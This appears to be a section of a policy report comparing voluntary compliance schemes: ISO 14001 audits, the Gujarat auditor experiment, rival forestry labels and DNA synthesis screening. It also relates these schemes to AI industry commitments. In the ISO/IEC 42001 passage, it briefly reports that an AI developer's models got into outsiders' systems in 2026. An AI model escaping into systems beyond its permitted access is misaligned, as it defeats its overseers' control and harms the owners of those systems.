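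Aravind and Christmann tested this in 2011 by separating certified facilities according to how well they implemented the standard. Overall, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly in performance. Facilities that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, but, as Ferron Vilchez (2016) summarises the study, those that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems performed no better than facilities that had never adopted it.

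This is symbolic adoption, and it happened despite outside audits. A yearly visit leaves staff time to stop following procedures and then update the records before the auditor returns. The auditor also has a commercial reason to be lenient, since a strict one may lose the client to a competitor.

*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, whether customers monitored them, whether they expected customers to punish failures, and their own capabilities. The brake factory has much more reason to follow the procedures all year if its customer sends engineers than if the customer only asks for a copy of the certificate.

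*ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions*, published by the Estonian standards body EVS, describes a more recent study of 83 countries over more than two decades. Countries with more certificates had lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output, especially where incomes were high and law enforcement was strong. But better regulation or cleaner industries, rather than the certificates, may explain the difference. EVS also has an interest in the standard's success.

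### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Studies of certified plants can't easily show whether auditors are too lenient, because researchers seldom have a second measurement to compare with the auditor's. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that included one. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required yearly environmental audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. These audits measured actual pollution and were required by law, unlike ISO 14001's voluntary audits of management systems, but the plants chose and paid their auditors, as certified companies do.

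The system's written rules were strict. An auditor had to visit a plant three times a year, could not audit it for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while carrying one out at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would typically have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

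The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
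- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the same engineers make unannounced repeat checks at some of the unreformed plants, to measure false reporting under the old system. False reporting was especially bad for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

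The next table gives the results for all the pollutants together, with the figures for the reformed system worked out from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. At the reformed plants, where the client could no longer choose its auditor and someone might check the auditor's work, these firms reported more violations than at the other plants. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors.

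About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

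The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed in this final survey, because the plants that cleaned up had been far above the limit and many remained above it. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the limit, but usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audit reports therefore gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to cut pollution.

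Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### How far the Gujarat result applies elsewhere

The experiment is the best evidence in this field that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report, because chance decided which plants had the reformed audits. But it tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Honest reporting rose noticeably when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher fees without repeat checks, for instance, might only give auditors more money for the same false reports.

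The plants' response also depended on the regulator's power to punish them. About a tenth of the plants had had their electricity or water cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. ISO has no comparable power over a certified factory, and Potoski and Prakash found no mechanism for punishing members that fail to meet the standard. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, but this harms a company only if its customers care about certification. Better audits of a voluntary scheme might therefore expose more failures without making companies correct them.

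Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than judgments about management. If two engineers measure the same chimney a few days apart and get very different results, probably either one of them is wrong or the plant has changed. But two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a factory's training is adequate, so repeat checks of ISO 14001 audits would need a more precise definition of a pass.

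Duflo and colleagues believe that the underlying conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They accept that auditors may have a stronger reason to protect their reputations in markets with a few large firms, but they doubt this is enough without oversight. The companies that signed the White House Accord in 2026 also choose their own auditors.

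### ISO/IEC 42001 for AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission applied the same approach to AI in ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires an organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI to run an AI management system. The organisation must write a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people and society, and correct problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and informing users, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. As with ISO 14001, the organisation hires its own certifier.

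Several large AI developers have certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for services including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other companies. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. Microsoft has a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Google Cloud has one for its own services. GlobalSTD's figures for 2024 cover sixteen management standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, so they don't measure how widely it has spread.

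A certificate covers only the activities the company includes in its scope. A cloud company can obtain one for the products it sells to businesses without an auditor examining how it trains its most capable model. Customers have to read the scope statement to find out whether the certificate covers training, internal use or only a finished product.

The standard also leaves out the most distinctive parts of a frontier safety framework: capability thresholds, particular tests for biological or hacking ability, and a commitment to pause. A company could assess the risk of its model helping to make a weapon, decide it was acceptable, document its reasons and pass the audit. Another company could reach the opposite decision about a similar model and also pass.

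A certificate still gives a customer some evidence that the company has named people responsible for AI risks and has a process for dealing with complaints and failures, which several published safety frameworks describe poorly. But it can't show that the safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic obtained its certificate more than a year before its models got into outsiders' systems in 2026. Those incidents don't prove that the auditor made a mistake, because the standard doesn't require an auditor to test whether a model can escape.

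## Competing certificates in forestry

Every ISO 14001 certificate is based on the same standard, whichever certifier issues it, but forestry certificates follow different rules because the wood industry and landowners responded to the first global forestry scheme by setting up their own. Researchers have studied this rivalry for more than twenty years to see whether competing standards weaken or strengthen one another.

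### How the rival schemes began

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Leading environmental groups then turned to certification, hoping it would achieve more, according to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007). Greenpeace and WWF helped start the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, along with forest companies and timber traders. The founding assembly had 130 participants from 26 countries.

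The FSC has ten principles, which cover workers' and indigenous people's rights, wildlife, planning and legal compliance. National and regional groups turn them into detailed standards, and environmental, social and economic interests have an equal say. Accredited certifiers audit a forest before it receives a certificate and once a year afterwards. When they find a fault, they issue a "corrective action request". A certificate lasts five years, but a manager who doesn't respond to a request can lose it sooner. The manager hires the certifier, as under ISO 14001.

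The American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) a year after the FSC began. Fischer and Lyon, in *Competing Environmental Labels*, describe it as an alternative that gave the industry's members more flexibility. The SFI also left the association in charge, whereas companies in the FSC had to share control with their critics. In May 2005 a group of environmental organisations took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that called the SFI "greenwashing" and compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse.

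The SFI and many other schemes now come under the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella body that endorses other organisations' schemes. Landowners' interests are prominent in its work. A PEFC report (2019) has chapters on keeping forestry profitable and protecting landowners' ability to operate.

### Where each scheme took hold

Fischer and Lyon report that by 2012 the FSC had certified 143 million hectares and the schemes under PEFC 232 million. Together they covered about 13% of the world's productive forests. Some forests are counted in both areas because their owners hold both certificates. PEFC estimated in 2019 that about 60% of Europe's forests had one or both certificates.

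By late 2014 the FSC had certified 28 million hectares in developing countries, equal to about a fifth of its 2012 world total. Most of its certified land was therefore in richer countries, largely in temperate and northern forests, even though tropical deforestation was an important reason for founding it.

The choice of scheme also varied among rich countries. *Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares how the FSC competed for legitimacy with schemes sponsored by industry or landowners in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. Sweden at one point had a fifth of the world's FSC-certified forest, while in most other places the FSC was losing ground to its rivals.

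Customer demand explains some of these choices. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) reports that forest managers in northern Mexico wanted FSC certificates to sell in Europe. In the south, the main push came from government agencies, which offered incentives because they lacked the staff to enforce forest law properly.

A company may also choose the certificate that its critics prefer. The Canadian company J.D. Irving first committed to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) partly to answer environmental groups and partly to stand out from competitors. But the disputes over its forestry drew some of its strongest critics into the FSC's process. Irving's support for the scheme later differed between the two regions where it had sought certificates.

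Small landowners have another reason to want their own scheme, because audits can cost them far more per hectare. A $10,000 audit would cost a company with 100,000 hectares 10 cents a hectare, and a family with 100 hectares $100 a hectare.

### Whether rival standards slide or climb

The first scheme in an industry may set strict rules that few producers can meet or lenient ones that most can. Either choice leaves room for a rival scheme to do the opposite.

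Researchers have made two predictions about competition between forestry certificates. The first is that producers will move to the easiest scheme and the others will loosen their rules to keep members. *Assembling an experimentalist regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2014) describes the worry that many overlapping schemes encourage such "forum shopping" and undermine regulation. The second prediction is that critics will compare the schemes in public, buyers will lose faith in the weaker one, and its sponsors will have to tighten it.

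Fischer and Lyon's model shows how a slide could happen. Buyers will pay more for a greener product, but they can learn how green it is only from a label. Each company chooses the label that earns it the most, or none. A label that requires an improvement of *s* earns the company *p(s) − θs*, where *p(s)* is the price premium and *θ* is the company's cost per unit of improvement.

In the simplest version, the premium is ln(1 + *s*), so each further improvement adds less to the premium than the one before. Companies' costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. Campaigners set their standard to maximize total improvement, while the industry sets its own to maximize profit. The last column of the table shows each standard multiplied by the share of companies that meet it.

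| Labels available | Campaigners' standard | Companies using it | Industry's standard | Companies using it | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' only | 9 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both | 9 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 |

If the campaigners' strict label is the only one, a company with a cost of 0.2 per unit of improvement adopts it and earns 2.30 − 1.80 = 0.50. Once the industry's lenient label appears, the company can earn 0.93 − 0.31 = 0.62 by switching, so its improvement drops from 9 to 1.53. A company with a cost of 0.5 would lose money on the strict label but can earn 0.93 − 0.77 = 0.16 on the lenient one, so its improvement rises from 0 to 1.53.

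These two effects cancel out exactly in this version, so the environment is no better off even though half the companies can now display a label, up from about a sixth. The industry also sets a lower standard than it would have without a rival, because the companies that can improve most cheaply have adopted the strict label.

Fischer and Lyon also ran simulations with other patterns of cost and demand. The industry loosened its standard in all of them, but the effect on the environment varied. A second label helped when only a few companies could improve cheaply, since those companies could meet the strict standard while others at least met the lenient one. It harmed the environment when companies had similar costs, or when most could improve cheaply and only a few could not. In those cases a single strict label would have covered much of the industry, and the lenient label mostly drew companies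 away from it.

They suggest that competition may therefore be useful while greener methods are new and harmful once those methods have spread. *How Does Eco-Label Competition Affect Environmental Benefits?* (2020) measures some of this by using geospatial data to estimate how costly compliance would be for different forests in Cameroon and Gabon.

### What happened to the forestry standards

The ratchet depends on campaigns against the industry's label, which the model leaves out. Environmental groups attacked the SFI for years, so forestry is a fair test of whether such campaigns work.

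In Finland, the rival schemes PEFC and the FSC started from quite different positions and became more alike. Several studies, including Overdevest's from 2010, attribute such convergence to competition, as each scheme responds to changes in the other and international buyers press their suppliers for similar assurances. American research also concludes that the FSC has influenced how its competitors make decisions, in addition to what it achieves through its own rules.

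This is evidence against the idea that the industry schemes drifted further from the FSC. It doesn't prove that standards rose overall, since two schemes can also converge if the stricter one loosens its rules. A comparison of the FSC's and SFI's American standards on 48 social and environmental issues gives another reason for caution, because its results are consistent with industry-backed schemes being strict mainly in ways that cost less. For instance, requiring a company to write a plan for protecting streams is cheaper than making it leave valuable trees standing beside them.

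The ratchet therefore probably works only if buyers can tell the labels apart and will stop accepting one that critics have discredited. If buyers accept any green label, the industry has little reason to match a rival's expensive rules, and Fischer and Lyon's slide becomes more likely.

### What several labels cost buyers

Few buyers have time to compare forestry standards clause by clause, and the number of environmental labels across all products makes it harder. A public index listed 410 such labels when Fischer and Lyon were writing. They cite a model in which a second label always helps the environment if buyers know which is stricter, but makes things worse if they don't.

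Environmental groups have done some of this comparison for buyers. WWF (2021) describes an assessment tool that it had applied to three forest certification schemes, including the FSC's, and planned to keep updating. WWF says schemes run by several kinds of interest group are better at making certificate holders comply. That may be true, but WWF helped found one such scheme, so buyers might want to check the claim against an independent source.

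A forest owner whose customers want different labels has to pay for two sets of audits, while an AI company can sign several overlapping codes at little cost.

Mutual recognition, in which one scheme accepts another's certificate as equal to its own, could reduce these costs. PEFC does something similar for the schemes it endorses by letting buyers rely on one name for wood from many countries. This did not settle the main dispute, between PEFC and the FSC, and some European forests still carry both certificates. The FSC lets manufacturers mix certified wood with certain kinds of uncertified wood, but they need a separate "controlled wood" certificate, and the arrangement doesn't treat a rival's standard as equivalent.

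Full recognition between schemes of unequal strictness would give companies a reason to leave the stricter one. In Fischer and Lyon's model, the strict label survives because buyers pay more for it. If recognition led shops to pay the same for both labels, even the company with the lowest costs would earn more by switching to the lenient one. Campaigners who considered the SFI a sham therefore had good reason to oppose giving its certificate the same standing as the FSC's.

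Buyers may never have paid much extra for the stricter label. Mehta quotes Simon Counsell, who was involved in the FSC's beginnings and later ran the Rainforest Foundation UK, as saying that a market premium for FSC products was impossible to get. Some producers want the certificate for other reasons, such as access to a market or a better reputation with environmental groups, but renewal is harder to justify without a premium. Of the at least 100 Mexican forests that had obtained FSC certificates since 1996, only 48 still had active ones when Blackman and colleagues wrote their 2015 paper.

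### Whether certified forests lose fewer trees

Blackman and colleagues used those Mexican certificates to test whether the FSC's scheme reduces deforestation. They compared 64 forests that had held a certificate at some point with 2,946 that never had, and counted each forest only in years when it had a valid government logging permit. They used satellite images with a resolution of 30 metres to measure how much of each forest was lost each year from 2001 to 2012.

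Certified forests tended to be larger and further from cities, where there is less pressure to clear land. A simple comparison could therefore have mistaken the effect of a remote location for an effect of certification. To avoid this, the researchers matched each certified forest to uncertified ones in the same region with similar terrain, size and management, which left 205 forests. They then looked at how clearing in each forest changed over time, so that they would not attribute low clearing to certification in forests that were already well run.

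Blackman and colleagues detected no effect of certification on forest loss. The forests in the matched comparison lost an average of about 0.11% of their area a year. The best estimate was that certification raised this rate by 0.03 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is wide enough that certification could have reduced clearing by roughly a quarter without the study detecting it. Separate tests for different regions, logging methods and years since certification also found no significant effect. The version published in 2018 also found no detectable effect.

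One likely reason is that Mexico's early certification programmes concentrated on forests that were already well run. An earlier study of more than 1,000 corrective action requests at 35 Mexican forests found that most concerned minor procedures, and that they dealt more with social, economic and legal matters than with the state of the forest. Certification may also have brought benefits that the satellite data couldn't show, such as less logging damage to the trees left standing.

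Studies elsewhere that accounted for differences between forests that seek certification and those that don't have mostly been just as discouraging. Research in Peru and Cameroon found no reduction in deforestation, and a study in the Brazilian Amazon found only minor environmental effects. In Indonesia, however, FSC forests had less deforestation, although they also had more gaps in the remaining forest.

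Evidence from audits is more favourable. A review of 129 FSC-certified forests in 21 countries found that most corrective action requests called for changes on the ground. But the Rainforest Alliance published the review, which assessed its own certification programme. Forest managers in the United States and Canada also reported substantial changes under the FSC and the SFI, though they were describing their own conduct.

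In a rare comparison of the two rival systems under the same law, researchers in Sweden used government inspection records to see how well forest owners followed the rules for areas of high conservation value. Neither FSC nor PEFC certification reduced violations.

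## Voluntary screening of synthetic DNA orders

Researchers can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want made. Nearly all of these customers have ordinary reasons, such as developing drugs or crops. But in 2002 American scientists made a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without a live virus to start from, which raised the possibility that someone could buy the parts of a dangerous pathogen.

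Companies screen orders to prevent this. They compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches something dangerous, an expert reviews the order and the company asks how the customer intends to use the DNA before deciding whether to fill the order. American law restricts who may receive certain sequences, but neither the United States nor Britain legally requires companies to screen.

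### How the industry agreed on a protocol

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

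Five German companies then drafted a code under which experts would review suspicious orders. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a rival standard that would check orders automatically against a list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics pointed out that many companies already exceeded this standard, and the two manufacturers withdrew the proposal by September. Environmental groups had hoped public criticism would have the same effect on weak forestry labels.

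GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies that November to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The consortium's Harmonized Screening Protocol closely resembles the German code. Members must screen every gene order and every customer, keep the records for eight years, and refuse or report suspicious orders. They may supply genes from regulated pathogens only to legitimate laboratories.

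To join the IGSC, a company has to demonstrate that it can screen orders. The IGSC doesn't require any retesting afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium. A member could therefore let its screening deteriorate for years without the IGSC finding out.

### Who belongs and who stays outside

The trade magazine GEN reported at the launch that the five founders made 80% of all synthesized genes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that the consortium represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Both claims are about genes, and many customers buy much shorter pieces of DNA, so the consortium's share of the whole market may be smaller. The consortium had 23 members in 2022 and now includes large Chinese companies such as BGI.

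The consortium looks much smaller when measured by number of companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, knows of more than 700 providers worldwide but found public evidence of screening at only 69. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But researchers IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to cost and the absence of clear rules rather than opposition to screening.

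### Why one careless provider matters so much

The benefit of one company's DNA screening depends on what other companies do, because a customer it refuses can try another. By contrast, a chemical plant that cuts its pollution benefits its neighbours whatever other plants do.

Suppose there are ten equal DNA providers, and each one that screens stops 90% of the dangerous orders it receives. The next table compares them with ten equal factories, each of which halves its pollution if it joins a voluntary scheme. The last two columns give the chance of stopping a dangerous customer who makes one attempt.

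| Companies taking part | Fall in total pollution | Customer picks a provider at random | Customer knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 25% | 45% | 0% |
| 9 of 10 | 45% | 81% | 0% |
| 10 of 10 | 50% | 90% | 90% |

With nine of ten firms as members, the pollution scheme achieves nine-tenths of what it could, but the screening scheme does nothing to stop a customer who knows to order from the tenth provider. A market share of 80% is therefore less reassuring for DNA screening than for forestry.

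Partial screening helps if dangerous customers don't know which companies are careless. These customers also take a risk with every order, since a company that refuses one may report it. Zakaria and colleagues therefore favour getting many more providers to do basic screening before asking for the most advanced methods. They argue that screening is one of several imperfect defences, alongside export controls and laboratory oversight, and that demanding too much at first could put smaller providers off screening. One of the four authors works for SecureDNA, which supplies screening software, so they are not entirely disinterested, but their argument would mostly favour simple, cheap tools.

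### What screening costs a provider

SecureDNA, which began as a project at MIT, and IBBIS already offer free screening software. The larger expense is the trained staff who investigate the orders it flags. In response to a US government consultation in 2020, companies and other interested parties said that screening took up a growing share of the cost of short DNA, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while the cost of expert staff did not fall. For example, if screening costs an average of $5 an order, it adds 5% to a $100 order but 20% to a $25 one.

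In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the problem from a provider's point of view. Screening delays some orders and occasionally requires turning down a sale, and a competitor that doesn't screen may get the business instead. Members therefore pay for a safer industry while non-members free-ride on it.

Analyses of the UK and the EU found that the benefits of screening exceed its costs. But most of the benefit goes to the public, and an honest customer has little reason to pay more or wait longer for a screened order. A supplier of car parts may need an environmental certificate to keep its largest customer, but DNA providers faced no comparable pressure from buyers until governments began to attach conditions to research funding.

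### The MIT test

In October 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT covertly tested providers by trying to order DNA from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024), who led the team, told the US Senate that 36 of the 38 companies shipped the DNA, and that the researchers received enough to make the virus. Zakaria and colleagues give the figure for IGSC members, from which the figure for non-members can be calculated.

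| Providers | Tested | Shipped | Share that shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC members | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Non-members | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| All | 38 | 36 | 95% |

Only one company in each group refused, so the four-point difference between members and non-members is not meaningful. But the test makes a large benefit from membership unlikely, at least for orders of this kind. If members had been only half as likely to ship as non-members, the chance of at least 12 of the 13 members shipping would have been about one in a thousand.

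Members may have ignored the protocol, or they may have followed it and still missed the orders because the standard or the software was inadequate. An auditor who checked only whether a company had a screening procedure might have passed many of the companies that failed MIT's test.

The result also does not mean that anyone who can buy DNA can start a pandemic. Some biosecurity specialists point out that turning DNA into a working virus takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from written instructions, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Esvelt himself said that the 1918 virus might not cause a pandemic today. But the companies were supposed to block such orders whether or not the customer had those skills, and on this occasion nearly all of them failed to.

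The IGSC issued a new version of its protocol in September 2024, two months after Esvelt's testimony. It said the update was meant to align the protocol with new government guidance, so it wasn't necessarily a response to the test. Providers have not generally defended the voluntary system as sufficient. Gammack calls it "largely an honor system" and writes that responsible companies agree it isn't good enough. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed bills that would make screening compulsory.

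### What covert testing can and cannot verify

The test revealed something that the consortium's entry check and the companies' own statements had not. The researchers could see whether a package arrived, so they didn't have to rely on a provider's description of its procedures. The providers also couldn't choose the tester or prepare for the test, much like the factories in Gujarat where independent engineers repeated auditors' readings without warning. Outsiders can therefore carry out fairly strong verification in an industry without a central inspector, provided that they can pose as customers.

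MIT's single test covered only about 5% of the known providers and one kind of order. UNMC, a Nebraska medical centre that relayed the findings, quotes the researchers as describing practices in October 2023. The test couldn't show how often screening wrongly delays honest customers, which also matters when deciding how strict screening should be. The researchers had no power to make companies correct their faults.

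Publishing the results is also difficult. Most voluntary schemes depend on the public knowing who has failed, so that customers can go elsewhere. A list of careless DNA providers would help honest customers avoid them, but it would also show dangerous customers where to order, moving them from the third column of the table above to the fourth. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims to keep bad actors from knowing which providers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

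The public can therefore learn how the industry performs as a whole, but someone has to receive the individual results in confidence and have the power to act on them. MIT's researchers did not have that power. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to develop regular tests, but it had not produced a method when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sentinel Bio supported a private alternative, and EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* set out plans to test providers in 2024 and 2025. EBRC intended to consult providers and law enforcement on the design, which could make companies more willing to accept the results.

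### From American guidance to a funding condition

The US government first published screening guidance in October 2010. It was voluntary even for government-funded laboratories, and some companies complained that it recommended less screening than they already did. A 2015 review found that most providers followed it anyway. The review also suggested requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, since these researchers made up a very large share of customers.

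The government took up that idea nine years later. In October 2023 it broadened its guidance to cover more kinds of genetic material and the benchtop machines that laboratories can use to make their own DNA. The White House released a framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from providers that followed the framework. This gave providers a financial incentive to comply, but they could qualify by stating that they did, and the government added no check on those statements.

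On 5 May 2025, nine days after the requirement was due to begin, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He asked for stronger enforcement and for ways to cover research without federal funding. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. For the 18 months between the order and the replacement, laboratories and providers did not know which rules would apply.

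*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has checked. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised.

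NIST will also run its own covert tests of suppliers and software. Unlike MIT, NIST will set the standard it tests against, and failure can have consequences. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

At the end of 2026 the policy is still mostly a plan. It takes effect in stages and won't be fully in force until October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted whether the funding would arrive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back or replace.

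The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimates that the federal government funds about 75% of American life sciences research, so roughly a quarter falls outside the rule. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone, since running two systems would be awkward. But the least careful supplier matters most, and a supplier that sells only to private customers has no new reason to screen.

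Only Congress can close this gap permanently, because a later president could revoke the policy, as Trump revoked Biden's order. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill, but in November NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two and pass the combined bill in its next session.

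The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. All three companies' own frameworks set thresholds for biological risk. DNA companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support compulsory screening, since a law would impose the same costs on their competitors. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn that large providers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might use the rules to protect their position. They suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce this risk.

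### Britain, the European Union and the rest of the market

Britain published its own guidance in October 2024. Under the guidance, providers should check every customer's identity, ask for updated details every 18 months, and keep records of dangerous sequences for at least three years. Compliance was still voluntary in June 2026, and Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

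The European Commission went further in December 2025 with its proposed Biotech Act. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen orders, whoever placed them, and report suspicious transactions. National authorities would audit providers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. A New Zealand bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over unrelated disputes about genetic modification.

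National rules can influence foreign providers. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so a supplier in China or Germany that wants their business has a reason to meet American standards. But the present policy directly covers only purchases by federally funded laboratories. If these made up 75% of American purchases, the policy would directly cover 23% to 30% of the world market. The true share is probably lower because drug companies are also major buyers.

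The proposed EU rules would cover private buyers too, but EU member states would share enforcement. If one country's auditors were lenient, a careless provider based there could undermine stricter checks elsewhere in the single market.

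## What the schemes have in common and where AI differs

The next table compares the AI pledges with the older schemes and adds two from the American electricity industry. The Climate Challenge programme of the 1990s asked power companies to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants.

| Scheme | What joining requires | Who checks | What a breach costs | What outsiders can observe | Measured result |
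|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Adopting the association's management codes | The company itself | Embarrassment before peers; expulsion on paper | Pollution, through a public register | No faster cuts in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
| ISO 14001 | A management system, plus an audit for a certificate | A certifier the company hires | Loss of the certificate | Who is certified, but not how well they follow the standard | Mixed; about 25 fewer days a year in breach of air rules in one study |
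| FSC forestry certificates | Meeting forest management standards | A certifier the manager hires | Loss of the certificate | Tree loss, by satellite | No detectable effect on forest loss in Mexico |
| DNA screening consortium | Showing once that it can screen orders | The consortium, on entry only | Little, because the consortium requires no retest | Whether a test order arrives | 12 of 13 members shipped DNA from the 1918 flu virus |
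| Climate Challenge | Writing its own plan to limit emissions | The company; the government reviews its reports | Nothing | Emissions, through federal data | No effect overall; lower emissions among early joiners |
| INPO | Opening plants to inspection and sharing operating data | INPO's inspectors | A poor grade in front of other chief executives; trouble with insurers | Accidents and shutdowns, but not the grades | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, in one modelling study |
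| Seoul AI commitments | Promising to publish a safety framework | The company; some invite outsiders | Bad publicity | Whether a framework exists | 12 of 20 signatories had published one by the end of 2025 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Making eight promises | Nobody | Bad publicity; possibly a consumer-law case | What companies disclose | An average score of 53% for published evidence |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Internal controls, a safety team and a board committee | An auditor the company hires | Bad publicity; possibly a consumer-law case | Little, since audits can stay private | None yet |
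| EU code of practice | Writing a framework and sending it to the AI Office | The AI Office | Fines, if the company also breaks the AI Act | At most a summary of the framework | None yet |

In most of these schemes, a company can break its promises with little consequence. INPO is the main exception among the purely voluntary schemes, and it also has the best reputation.

That reputation rests on weaker evidence than the poor reputation of some other schemes. A public register recorded pollution, so researchers could show that Responsible Care had not sped up pollution cuts. INPO keeps its grades confidential, and nobody can compare members with non-members because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Some schemes may look good partly because nobody has been able to test them properly.

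Good tests of whether a scheme works are rare, even for schemes that advertise outside checks. *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020), by STAP, a scientific panel that advises an international environmental fund, found only 37 studies that tried to measure the effects of certification programmes.

### Which companies join and which ones act

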